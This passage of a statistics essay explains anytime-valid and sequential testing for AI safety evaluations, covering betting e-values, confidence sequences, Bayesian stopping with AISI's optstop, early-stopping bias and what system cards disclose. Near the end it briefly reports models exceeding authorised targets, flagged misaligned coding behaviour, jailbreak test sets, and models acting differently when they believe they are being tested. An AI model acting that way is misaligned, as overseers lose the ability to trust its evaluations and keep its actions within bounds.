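*Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2011) traces this result to mathematician Jean Ville's 1939 thesis. The gambler's wealth at the moment of quitting is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running total that gives an e-value under every quitting rule.

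### A p-value that is valid at any stop

Ville's result also gives a p-value. Let M be the highest wealth the gambler has reached so far. 1/M is 0.03 or less only if M has reached 1/0.03, and under the null hypothesis the chance of that ever happening is at most 3%. The same argument works for any other threshold, so 1/M is a valid p-value whenever the run stops.

The table tracks a run in which only the 250th answer is harmful. The last column gives the ordinary p-value, which is valid only if the evaluator planned to analyze the results only once, at that point.

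| Answers | Harmful | Wealth | Highest wealth | Anytime-valid p-value | Ordinary p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $2.47 | $2.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 249 | 0 | $9.52 | $9.52 | 0.105 | 0.082 |
| 250 | 1 | $0.95 | $9.52 | 0.105 | 0.286 |
| 400 | 1 | $3.70 | $9.52 | 0.105 | 0.090 |
| 587 | 1 | $20.10 | $20.10 | 0.0498 | 0.019 |

The evaluator can stop at any row and report the anytime-valid p-value at that point. This is also the p-value for the whole run, and it needs no adjustment for the number of earlier looks or the reason the run ended.

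The evaluator can also resume a run that ended without a claim, which a Pocock boundary doesn't allow. After 300 harmless answers, the wealth is $15.10. If the budget runs out then and more funding arrives a month later, another 32 harmless answers bring the wealth past $20.

Because the p-value is based on the highest wealth reached, it stays at 0.0498 if the 588th answer is harmful, even though the wealth falls to $2.01. The error guarantee still holds, but the evidence now looks much weaker. Shafer and colleagues consider a high peak less impressive than an equally high current value, so a reader would want to know both the p-value and the e-value when the evaluation stopped.

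E-values and p-values are also easy to confuse. An e-value of 20 always gives a p-value of 0.05 or less, but an ordinary p-value of 0.05 converts to an e-value much smaller than 20. One conversion formula in the paper by Shafer and colleagues gives only 2.2.

### The cost in sample size

An evaluator who wants to be able to stop at any time usually needs more answers to make the same claim. The next table gives the number of answers needed to show that the rate is below 1%, with an error limit of 0.05.

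| Harmful answers | Single planned analysis | Betting with a 0.1% target | Extra answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 | 11% |
| 1 | 473 | 587 | 24% |
| 2 | 628 | 842 | 34% |
| 4 | 913 | 1,353 | 48% |

The comparison makes the single analysis look better than it is, because its evaluator has to choose a row before the run. An evaluation of a very safe model can still finish sooner on average with betting than under the two-look plan, as the 1% example showed.

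The number of extra answers needed depends on how the gambler bets. A gambler who bets everything on "harmless" every time reaches $20 after 299 harmless answers, the same number the single analysis needs, but loses everything at the first harmful answer. An evaluator who commits in advance to giving up the claim after one harmful answer can therefore check the ordinary p-value as often as they like without needing extra answers.

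*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that when a test compares two specific hypotheses and has a hard deadline, the best betting strategy has the same structure as the classical best test for a fixed sample. Most of the extra answers are therefore needed because the evaluation doesn't commit to a length.

An evaluator who can't predict the model's rate of harmful answers can split the opening dollar evenly between two gamblers, one betting on a 0.1% target and the other on a 0.5% target. The evaluator then needs 387 answers if none is harmful and 1,246 if four are. This takes more answers than the 0.1% target alone if the model is very safe, and fewer if it is mediocre. The guarantee still holds because the gamblers' combined wealth can't grow on average under the null hypothesis.

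In very long runs, anytime-valid methods keep losing precision relative to ordinary ones, but slowly. Shafer and colleagues compared the range of results that each method would accept as consistent with a fair coin. At the 1% level, the anytime-valid range was less than twice as wide as the ordinary one for any number of tosses from 100 to 10,000.

Whether the freedom to stop at any time is worth this depends on how the results arrive. Michael Scott Lindon of Netflix argues that anytime-valid tests are better than scheduled looks for testing software updates, which companies try on a few devices while monitoring the data in real time. An evaluation with an automatic grader is similar. If human experts return grades in three batches, the evaluator has only three chances to stop and gains little from a method that allows hundreds.

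### What can still break the guarantee

Betting protects against errors from stopping early, but not from hiding results. Shafer and colleagues warn that the number is a p-value only if the experimenter would have reported it regardless of its value. If an evaluator publishes only on reaching $20, at least 95% of models at the 1% rate would go unreported, and every report about such a model would be wrong. Starting again with a fresh dollar after a bad run, without reporting that run, causes the same problem.

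The bets must also be fair given everything the evaluator has already seen. If the model has given a harmless answer to a prompt, a second attempt at that prompt is more likely than usual to be harmless, so a gambler who bets on it at the original odds has an unfair advantage. The evaluator can avoid this by betting on one result per prompt.

### Confidence sequences

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each answer, with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval limits the chance of a miss to 5% only at a single sample size fixed in advance.

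*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds confidence sequences from bets. The evaluator runs a separate betting game against every possible rate and keeps each rate until the gambler betting against it reaches $20. The gambler betting against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

Suppose 4 of 1,000 answers are harmful. An ordinary exact 95% interval for the harmful rate runs from 0.11% to 1.02%. A confidence sequence that spreads its weight evenly over all rates from 0% to 100% runs from 0.02% to 1.8% at that point. Most of that weight is on rates that nobody expected, and spreading it only over rates up to 5% narrows the interval to between 0.04% and 1.4%.

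Hsu and Shekhar tried to shorten runs further by choosing informative questions, using older models' results to predict which questions the new model would get right. In simulations, no selection method was best in every case, and random selection was often competitive. If some questions have a very small chance of being selected, the gambler also has to bet cautiously, and the intervals shrink more slowly.

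*CELEUS* (2026) reports larger savings on real data. The method uses a small model's predictions in place of missing grades, and corrects them using the answers already graded. It needed 3,242 graded answers to get an interval 5 points wide on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while a standard betting method needed 8,144. A version with random selection and no small model needed 5,110, so more than half of the saving came from better use of the answers already graded.

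In a simulation from the same paper, Cer-Eval, an earlier method without an anytime-valid guarantee, stopped when its 95% interval was narrow enough. The interval missed the true value 16% of the time instead of 5%, while the betting methods missed it 2% to 3% of the time. Repeated checking was one fault in Cer-Eval, and another was that it used the same data to group the questions and to calculate the interval.

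### Audits that choose prompts along the way

Auditors looking for failures often choose each prompt after seeing the previous answer, and may test only 10 to 50 cases. Zhou and colleagues designed their betting test for this situation. Their null hypothesis is that the system meets a minimum accuracy on every group of queries that makes up at least 5% of use. If this is true, bets on failure lose or break even on average whichever group the auditor picks, so the auditor can choose groups on a hunch.

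A short run can show a failure. Suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the auditor suspects that accuracy for one group is 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 2.35 and each correct one by 0.72. Eight wrong answers in 20 bring the wealth to $19.13, and a ninth would push it over $20.

In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, an auditor who knew where the failure was needed as few as 15 to 25 cases to show it. They also tested a system that extracts details such as housing problems from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An automated auditor that was not given the categories at the start learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

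Passing an audit is harder to interpret. To assess a pass, Zhou and colleagues use a second bet, against the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a failure within a set budget of cases. They prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before the auditor has used the whole budget. In their simulations, systems with failures often passed when the auditor searched badly. A pass therefore shows that the system is sound everywhere only if the auditor would eventually have found any failure that existed.

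An audit in which the evaluator chooses prompts along the way can't support the claim that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful. That claim is about an average over a fixed mixture of prompts, which the chosen prompts no longer represent. An evaluator who moved to easier prompts after each harmful answer could make almost any model pass.

### Comparing two systems

To compare two systems, evaluators can give both the same tasks and bet only on those where exactly one succeeds. If neither system is better, each is equally likely to win such a task. *PACE* (2026) uses this bet to decide whether an AI agent that modifies itself should keep a change. The gambler stakes a fraction λ of the money on the new version, so a win multiplies the money by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. With λ at 0.5, the gambler needs eight straight wins to pass $20.

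In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao applied a similar test to methods of running a language model under a time limit, such as answering at once or sampling several answers. The method that appeared best varied with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached the threshold of 20. The largest e-value was 3.675, from a comparison in which the two methods differed on only 3 of 120 prompts. Correcting for all the comparisons in the study would have raised the threshold to 1,440.

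Gao's study got this result because it had too little data, not because anytime-valid tests have less statistical power. A bet at even odds can at most double the money, so the three prompts on which the methods differed could never produce an e-value above 8. An ordinary one-sided test would also have failed, since its p-value would have been 0.125 even if all three prompts favoured the same method.

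With more data, an anytime-valid test is only slightly less able to distinguish models than an ordinary test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The anytime-valid test left five of nine pairs unresolved, while an ordinary test left four.

### Why a posterior ignores the stopping rule

Some statisticians think that the reason for stopping shouldn't matter. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which gives each possible rate of harmful answers a probability before the test. It multiplies each probability by the probability of the observed answers at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the probability of each rate given the data.

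The stopping rule does not affect this calculation. If one particular answer out of 587 is harmful, the probability of that sequence at rate r is r(1 − r)^586, whether the evaluator planned 587 answers or stopped because the results looked good. The decision to stop depended on the unknown rate only through the answers, so it affects every rate equally and cancels out.

The psychologist Ward Edwards and colleagues concluded in 1963 that researchers may collect data until they run "out of time, money, or patience". Shafer and colleagues contrast this with a 1961 objection from Peter Armitage, who showed that even a Bayesian can sometimes keep sampling until the data support a conclusion chosen in advance.

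Both sides are right, because they count different things. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models, half with a 1% harmful rate and half with a 0.1% rate, and passes each one if its wealth ever reaches $20. All 500 models with the lower rate eventually pass, along with about 25 of the others, so about 5% of the models that pass are unsafe. If the prior gives each rate a 50% chance, the posterior probability that a model is unsafe when it passes is also about 5%. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) calls this match calibration and shows that it holds under any stopping rule, provided the prior doesn't depend on that rule.

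Calibration requires the right prior. If 900 of the 1,000 models were unsafe, about 45 unsafe models and all 100 safer ones would pass, so 31% of the passing models would be unsafe. An evaluator who still used the 50% prior would report a 5% chance that a passing model is unsafe. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) argues that this matters in practice because researchers often use default priors that they don't fully believe.

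A type I error rate instead concerns models at the limit, however common they are, and it does depend on the stopping rule. Suppose the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and the evaluator stops as soon as the posterior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. If the evaluator checks after every answer, up to 1,000 answers, a model with a rate of exactly 1% has about a 12% chance of passing. If the number of answers is unlimited, that model will eventually pass. The posterior is still calibrated over all the models that the prior describes, because very few of them are that close to the 1% limit.

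### How optstop decides when to stop

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free Bayesian stopping tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The tool tracks a 97% credible interval, a range with a 97% posterior probability of containing the true rate, both for repeated attempts at one prompt and for the whole group of prompts. It can stop testing at either level separately.

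The main rule stops sampling when the interval is narrower than the evaluator's target width. A second rule, called stabilisation, fits a line to the recent widths and stops when the line is nearly flat, because more data is then barely narrowing the interval. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. This delays stopping when a rare success, which in a safety test would be a harmful answer, might be the most important finding.

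Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 prompts, ten attempts per prompt, and a target width of 5 percentage points. The models completed every planned attempt while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare early and full results from the same run. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early scores differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

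AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a post announcing the tool, says these savings have no impact on score estimates. The paper's evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. When Pilditch compared the early and full results prompt by prompt, they met the test for equivalence in six settings and were inconclusive in three, though a combined analysis of all nine found a negligible difference.

As in the IBM experiments, much of the saving comes from accepting a less precise score. The main benefit of optstop is that the evaluator doesn't have to guess the sample size. Pilditch also took random samples of the same size as optstop's, and their scores were about as close to the full result as optstop's were.

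An average difference of 0.006 is small for a model that scores 50%, but it is more than half of a 1% safety limit. The main experiment also never triggered the safeguard for low rates, because the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time.

Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on artificial data. When the success rate was about 1% (0.65% in the sample), optstop without the fivefold factor stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%, about four times the sample rate. With the factor, it continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%.

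In that test, the safeguard switched on below 10%, but in the released version it switches on below 1%. The run without the safeguard stopped with an estimate of 2.7%. If the tool compares that kind of estimate with its 1% threshold, the released version's safeguard might not have prevented the early stop.

The stabilisation rule has had even less testing under normal conditions. It worked on artificial data when its slope limit was 100 times looser than the default, but at the default settings it would not have stopped any of the nine main runs.

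### Why optstop does not give a trial-wide bound

optstop measures a rate and doesn't test a claim about it. It has no null hypothesis and sets no limit on how often an unsafe model may pass. Its 97% is a posterior probability that depends on the prior and the model of the data, so it doesn't mean that the evaluator will be wrong at most 3% of the time.

In Pilditch's simulations with moderate variation between prompts, nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, even without early stopping. When the true rate was exactly zero, the intervals never contained it. For a safety test, this second error is cautious, because it makes a harmless model look slightly harmful.

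A narrow interval can also be too high to support the claim. With a simple prior that treats all rates as equally likely, a run with no harmful answers reaches a width of 5 points after 68 answers, but the interval still extends to almost 5%. With the fivefold factor, the run takes 348 answers and the interval ends just below 1%. optstop uses a more complex model, so its numbers would differ, but an evaluator with a 1% limit would need a target width well below 5 points.

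An evaluator could add a rule that the model passes if the whole interval is below 1%. To find the error rate of that procedure, they would have to simulate it many times, including the stopping rules, for models at the 1% limit.

The evaluator can also let optstop decide when to stop and base the safety claim on a bet. The evaluator puts the prompts in random order, bets on the first answer to each, and makes the claim only if the wealth has reached $20. The betting guarantee holds under any stopping rule, including optstop's, so a model at the 1% limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

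## Estimated rates and confidence intervals after an early stop

A p-value or a bet can show that a model's harmful rate is below 1%, but readers usually also want to know the rate itself. The obvious estimate is the raw rate, the number of harmful answers divided by the total number of answers. If the evaluation stopped early because the results were good, the raw rate tends to make the model look safer than it is, even if the p-value is valid.

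### Why early stops exaggerate

Results vary widely early in a run, and a stopping boundary ends the run once they are favourable enough. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the protocol for a review of such trials, calls this stopping at a "random high". If the run continued, the result would usually move back towards the true rate.

The 400/1,000 plan makes this easy to calculate, because a run can stop early only with a raw rate of 0%. If every run continued to 1,000 answers, the raw rate would average the true rate, p. Stopping at 400 leaves out any harmful answers among the last 600, which would have added 0.6p on average. The chance of stopping there is (1 − p)^400, so the average raw rate is:

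p × [1 − 0.6 × (1 − p)^400]

| True rate | Runs that stop at 400 | Average raw rate if the run continues | Average raw rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 67% | 0.18% | 0.06% |
| 0.5% | 13% | 0.53% | 0.46% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.01% | 0.99% |

Runs that stop early tend to underestimate the rate of harmful answers, while runs that continue tend to overestimate it because they have already produced at least one. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) also describes opposite biases in clinical trials, where trials stopped early tend to overestimate a treatment's effect and full-length trials tend to underestimate it.

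A valid p-value doesn't prevent the reported rate from being too low. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% passes the plan 4.2% of the time, which is within the error limit. But it can pass only with at most four harmful answers in 1,000, so the reported rate in every passing run is 0.4% or less. The error limit controls how often such a model passes, but not how wrong the reported rate is when it does. The same problem affects models that should pass. A model with a true rate of 0.5% passes 46% of the time, always with a raw rate below its true one.

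The bias also affects other results from the same run. ICH warns that estimates for a trial's secondary outcomes may be biased too. If a safety run stops after 400 harmless answers, the raw rate is 0% for every kind of harm it covered.

Stopping for futility has the opposite effect. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* reports that trials stopped for futility can substantially underestimate a treatment's benefit. The stricter futility rule described earlier stops a run with two or more harmful answers in the first 400, so any run it stops has a raw rate of at least 0.5%. If the model's true rate is 0.1%, the raw rate is at least five times too high.

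### How large the exaggeration is

Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million small drug trials with one interim look and an O'Brien–Fleming threshold. Among the trials that stopped early, the median apparent reduction in risk was 55%, while the median true reduction was 39%. The typical overestimate was 15 percentage points, compared with 5 points for significant results from the same kind of trial run to its planned end with no interim look. When much larger trials stopped early, the typical overestimate was 2 points.

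Even a trial with no interim look overestimates a drug's effect if people pay attention to it only when the result is significant. Raising the required z-statistic from 2 to 3 reduced the overestimate only from 15.7 to 14.5 points, and raising it to 4 still left 11.1. The number of events, such as heart attacks, mattered much more. It took about 250 events to keep the overestimate below 5 points. Fewer than 1% of the stopped trials had tested a harmful drug, so the drugs usually did work, but less well than the trials estimated.

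These numbers depend on how effective the simulated drugs were. Liu and Garrison used a panel's guess that half of them had no effect, and a more pessimistic guess raised the typical overestimate to 24 points. For real trials, *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, another review protocol, puts the average overestimate of relative benefit at about 30%.

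*Estimating Treatment Effects After a Positive Initial Interim Analysis*, by Soon, Marschner and colleagues, examined 71 cancer trials that had a positive first interim analysis and a later analysis. The first hazard ratios tended to show a larger benefit than the later ones. For overall survival, the difference was greater when the first analysis came earlier, but for survival without a relapse or similar event, the data were too uncertain to show such a trend. The later analyses normally include the early data, which would hide some of the exaggeration. But some treatments become less effective over time, which would make even an accurate first estimate look exaggerated.

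Asikanius and colleagues consider the bias "not practically relevant" except in extreme situations. Their simulated trial stopped after about two-thirds of the planned deaths had occurred, with a hazard ratio of 0.689 and a 95% interval from 0.535 to 0.881. Adjusting for the design changed the ratio to 0.691 and the interval to 0.540 to 0.883.

This example is weaker evidence than it looks. The trial stopped at its first look for benefit, where stagewise ordering requires no adjustment. A standard approximation that uses only the number of deaths and ignores interim looks gives almost exactly the "adjusted" interval. The small change therefore probably comes from using a different formula, and it can't show how much trials that stop at this point exaggerate the benefit.

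Distinguishing the bias among runs that stopped early from the average bias across all runs helps reconcile the evidence. Robertson and colleagues show that the bias among early stops can be large in small trials, but that small trials seldom stop early when the true effect is small. The average bias across all trials is much smaller. They also cite work showing that a review that leaves out trials stopped early can be substantially biased, because the remaining trials tend to underestimate the effect.

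Someone combining evaluations should include the runs that stopped early. Under the safety plan, a thousand runs on models with a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% would produce about 598 harmful answers in 598,000, which is the correct rate. Averaging the thousand raw rates would give 0.06%, and using only the full-length runs would give 0.18%.

### How to calculate an adjusted estimate

The adjusted p-value tests a single rate, 1%, but the evaluator can repeat the calculation for any other rate r. Let P(r) be the probability of a result that ranks at least as high as the observed one when the true rate is r. With stagewise ordering, P(r) for 4 harmful answers in 1,000 is the chance of stopping at 400 plus the chance of continuing and finishing with at most 4 harmful answers. P(1%) is the adjusted p-value, 0.042, and P(r) rises as r falls.

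The median-unbiased estimate is the rate at which P(r) = 0.5. For measurements on a continuous scale, it is equally likely to be too high or too low. After 4 harmful answers out of 1,000, it is 0.48%, compared with a raw rate of 0.40%. Most of this difference arises because harmful answers are counted in whole numbers, which makes the estimate tend to be too high. Even with no early look, the same calculation gives 0.47%.

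The adjusted interval is calculated from the same function, P(r). A two-sided 95% interval contains the rates at which P(r) is between 0.025 and 0.975. A safety claim needs only an upper limit, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which P(r) = 0.05.

A repeated confidence interval doesn't require an ordering of the possible results. The evaluator widens the ordinary interval at every look so that there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. For normally distributed measurements, the interval at each look is the raw estimate plus or minus the boundary's z-statistic times the standard error. In the safety plan, the evaluator can use a 98.2% upper limit at 400 answers and a 97.1% upper limit at 1,000. The chances that these limits are too low, 1.8% and 2.9%, add up to less than 5%.

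The table gives the upper limits for the safety plan. The ordinary limit ignores the early look.

| Result | Ordinary 95% limit | Adjusted 95% limit | Repeated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% | 1.00% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.47% | 0.75% | 0.54% |
| 2 of 1,000 | 0.63% | 0.79% | 0.70% |
| 3 of 1,000 | 0.77% | 0.87% | 0.85% |
| 4 of 1,000 | 0.91% | 0.97% | 1.00% |
| 5 of 1,000 | 1.05% | 1.08% | 1.14% |

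After 0 of 400, the ordinary and adjusted limits are the same, as the two p-values were. After 4 of 1,000, the adjustment raises the limit from 0.91% to 0.97%. If the true rate is just above 0.77%, the ordinary limits under this plan are below the true rate in 8% of runs, when they should be below it in at most 5%.

The adjusted limit has the same kind of floor as the adjusted p-value, so one harmful answer in 1,000 gives a limit of 0.75% instead of the ordinary 0.47%. The repeated limit has no such floor, but at each look it is 1.00% for the weakest result that can pass. At 400 answers, a run passes only if it has no harmful answers, so the repeated limit is 1.00% and makes the best possible result look marginal. The repeated limit is more useful for a run that may continue after crossing its boundary.

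### What the adjustment leaves uncorrected

The adjusted limit is too low in at most 5% of all runs, but it can be too low in more than 5% of the runs that stop early. If a model's true rate is 1%, every run that stops at 400 answers gives a limit of 0.75%, which is too low. The overall guarantee still holds because only 1.8% of that model's runs stop there.

*Confidence Intervals for Adaptive Trial Designs II* measures this difference with simulations based on a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. The trial had two looks at the data and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. When the true effect matched the one in the trial, 31% of the simulated trials stopped early. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true effect.

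| Interval | All trials | Trials that stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| Adjusted | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Repeated | 97.3% | 99.5% |

Stagewise adjustment changes nothing at a first look, so the difference between 90.7% and 93.0% must come from how each method calculates the standard error. In simulations where the true effect was small and early stops were rare, fewer than half of the ordinary intervals from early stops contained the true effect. The repeated interval avoided this problem but was about 50% wider than the ordinary one.

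Statisticians can instead calculate a conditional interval, which compares the result only with other runs that stopped at the same look. The simplest version performed badly after early stops and was often so wide that it included an effect of zero, which the trial's test had just rejected. Two modified versions did better, and Soon and colleagues found that a related estimate removed the exaggeration in their cancer trials.

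Under the safety plan, a confidence interval conditional on stopping early would be useless. Every run that stops at 400 has the same result, 0 of 400, so comparing one such run with the others gives no information about the rate.

### What the guidelines recommend

ICH's draft E20 guideline calls for "limited to no bias" in the main estimate and for confidence intervals that contain the true effect at the stated rate. It says companies should plan methods that adjust both the estimate and the intervals for interim looks. Its section on estimation does not specify whether to judge bias over all trials or only over those that stopped early. This choice matters a great deal for a run that stops at its first look.

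*Confidence Intervals for Adaptive Trial Designs II* (Robertson et al., 2025) deliberately leaves the choice of interval to researchers. It advises them to decide at the planning stage which properties matter most, and to compare the candidate methods over a range of plausible true effects. The analysis plan should then name one primary interval and label any others as supplementary, so that nobody can pick the most favourable one afterwards. The final report should name the method and, if the interval is an ordinary one, warn readers about any shortfall in coverage or state that it is negligible.

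Few trials follow this advice. The paper cites a survey of 425 articles on two-stage trials, only 2% of which reported an adjusted interval. Robertson and colleagues' paper on estimates describes another survey, in which 3 of 46 trials that stopped early disclosed any correction for bias.

### Whether the interval should come before the p-value

If the evaluator calculates the adjusted upper limit and the adjusted p-value using the same ordering of possible outcomes, the limit is below 1% exactly when the p-value is below 0.05. Which one the report presents first therefore can't change whether the model passes.

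The upper limit is more useful to most readers than the p-value because it is a harmful rate, which they can compare with their own requirement. A reader who needs the rate to be below 0.8% can see that 0 of 400 meets that requirement and 4 of 1,000 does not. The p-values of 0.018 and 0.042 apply only to the evaluator's limit of 1%. The upper limit also shows that a raw rate of 0% doesn't rule out a true rate of 0.7%.

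However, the interval's confidence level has to match the test's significance level. The usual two-sided 95% interval after 4 of 1,000 ends at 1.02%, even before any adjustment, so it would seem to contradict a run that had passed a one-sided test at 0.05. The evaluator should report the one-sided 95% limit, which is the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval.

The strongest reason to keep the p-value prominent is that a hypothesis test decides the claim at a time fixed in advance. Asikanius and colleagues discuss a European Medicines Agency paper that says decisions should rest on effect estimates and not on p-values alone. They object that this makes it unclear when regulators will accept a result, because later data could appear to reverse a rejection of the null hypothesis.

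A model card can keep the original claim and still report the interval first. In the earlier example, the run stopped with no harmful results in 400 answers, and then one of 40 late answers was harmful. The upper confidence limit on the harmful rate, using all 440 answers, is 1.07%. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs that limit more than the original p-value of 0.018.

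## What model cards report and how to word a result from a halted run

Readers can check an adjusted p-value or interval only if the report also states how many answers the evaluators planned to collect, when they planned to analyze them, and what threshold applied at each analysis. Medical researchers have had CONSORT, a checklist for trial reports, since 1996, but many still leave out some of these details.

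### How trial reports describe an early stop

Stevely, Dimairo and colleagues (2015), in *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, examined the reports of 68 trials with planned interim looks. The reports came out between 2001 and 2014, mostly in high-impact journals. Of the 68 trials, 46 stopped early:

| Reason for stopping | Trials |
|---|---|
| Futility | 22 |
| Benefit | 10 |
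| Poor recruitment or lack of money | 6 |
| Futility and safety | 5 |
| Safety | 2 |
| Futility and outside information | 1 |

Readers could therefore learn why each of these trials stopped, but often not what rule it had followed. The stopping criteria were missing from 22 of the 68 reports, though disclosure improved over time, from 16 of 34 reports lacking them up to 2010 to 6 of 34 after that. Without the criteria, a reader who learns that a trial "stopped for benefit" can't tell whether the result crossed a boundary or just looked good to the people watching it.

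The researchers in 52 of the trials also did not explain how they kept interim results from influencing the rest of the trial. In half of the trials, Stevely and colleagues couldn't tell whether the methods had changed during the trial, because the protocol and its amendments were not available. Three-quarters of the trials were cancer trials, and the main search used a single database, so the exact percentages may not apply to other fields.

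Stevely and colleagues thought an extended checklist would help, and one for adaptive designs appeared in 2020. It asks researchers to describe their planned interim looks at the data and their decision rules, give the planned sample size at each look, and explain any important unplanned change. It also asks them to state whether anyone had seen interim results before the change.

Asikanius and colleagues recommend the extension and add sample paragraphs for a trial report. Their paragraph on a stop for benefit gives the planned number of deaths and the threshold at that interim analysis, then the actual number and the recalculated threshold. It then reports the observed hazard ratio with its interval, the committee's recommendation, the sponsor's decision and the date of the next analysis.

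The paragraph reports the observed hazard ratio of 0.689 beside the threshold of 0.729, without a p-value. The usual approximation gives a p-value of about 0.003, against a threshold of 0.0117, so the researchers could have reported "p = 0.003" or "p < 0.05". Printing the threshold beside the result avoids that choice and shows directly that the trial crossed its boundary. This works equally well for an AI evaluation, where the evaluator can write "3 harmful answers in 1,000, against a limit of 4".

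The example paragraph for a futility stop has the same form. In it, the trial stops with a hazard ratio of 1.07 after 132 deaths, and the plan was to stop if the ratio was 1 or higher after about 129 deaths. Asikanius and colleagues don't say whether the treatment works, because a futility stop doesn't support either answer.

They also include dates, and one is wrong. The sponsor approves the stop for benefit on 22 May 2023, two weeks before the committee meets to recommend it. This is harmless in a made-up example, but in a real report it would be a good reason to ask who saw the results and when, and readers could notice it only if the report included dates.

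### What the latest system cards disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more than 200 pages and covers seven areas of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. Google publishes shorter documents, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page describes as "simple, structured overviews". The card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October.

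Model cards come out in quick succession. Anthropic released the successors to both of its September models on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google's index lists cards for three successive Flash models, dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September. With so little time between releases, a deadline could easily cut an evaluation short, so readers can reasonably ask whether one did.

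A declared stopping boundary is hard to find in any of these developers' cards. The table of contents in Anthropic's September card lists dozens of evaluations but has no entry for interim looks or stopping rules, so any stopping rule would have to appear in the text on a particular evaluation.

The lack of a boundary doesn't show that anyone stopped early. Many safety tests use a fixed set of prompts. One of OpenAI's tests, for example, uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. An evaluator who runs the whole set and analyses it once doesn't need a boundary, but should tell readers so with a sentence such as "We ran all 500 prompts and analysed the results once."

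#### Intervals

OpenAI reports the refusal rates in that jailbreak test with 95% confidence intervals. In a test with harmful images, it reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on hate but says the decline "is not statistically significant". Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's score on factual questions as slightly below its predecessor's, "within error bars".

Both statements may be correct, but as in the telemedicine studies, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the new model is as good as the old one. For example, if the old model gives 4 harmful answers to 200 prompts and the new one gives 10, the difference isn't significant at the 0.05 level. To show that the new model is no worse, the evaluator has to choose the largest acceptable increase in advance, and the confidence interval for the difference must lie below it.

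#### Sample sizes

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The previous model did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. The announcement does not give the number of cases.

Even very few cases would be enough to distinguish Astra's 0% from 48%. If its true rate were 48%, the chance of no violations in five independent cases would be 0.52^5, or 0.038. But "0%" means little without the number of cases. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate is 13.9% after 20 cases with no violations and 0.99% after 300.

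By contrast, the system card gives a number for a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work. Across more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor.

The number of cases also matters when a rate differs between models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user cheema, discusses how often Anthropic's models act on an internal belief that they are in a test. Anthropic reported this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. That 7-point difference would be about one standard error with 100 transcripts per model, and could easily be chance, but it would be more than three standard errors with 1,000 per model. According to cheema, confusing wording and incomplete results also leave the true prevalence unclear.

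#### Which run the score comes from

A score can also mislead if the evaluator chose it from several runs. Fortune (2026) pointed out a note on OpenAI's announcement of Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that rerunning evaluations under different conditions is quick and good for marketing. They also said the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

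Whether it is fair to report the maximum depends on the test. For a dangerous ability such as hacking, the highest score is the cautious choice, because the main risk is underestimating the model. For refusals, the highest score leaves out the settings at which the model is least safe. Suppose a model responds harmfully 1% of the time at all five effort levels, and the evaluator applies the 400/1,000 plan separately at each. The chance that the model passes at one or more levels is 19%, compared with 4.2% at a single level chosen in advance.

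OpenAI takes the cautious approach in another jailbreak test, in which an attacker adapts to the model's answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Readers can't interpret the result without knowing n, because a model that fails 1% of independent attempts would pass a test of ten attempts 90% of the time but a test of a hundred only 37% of the time.

#### Versions and corrections

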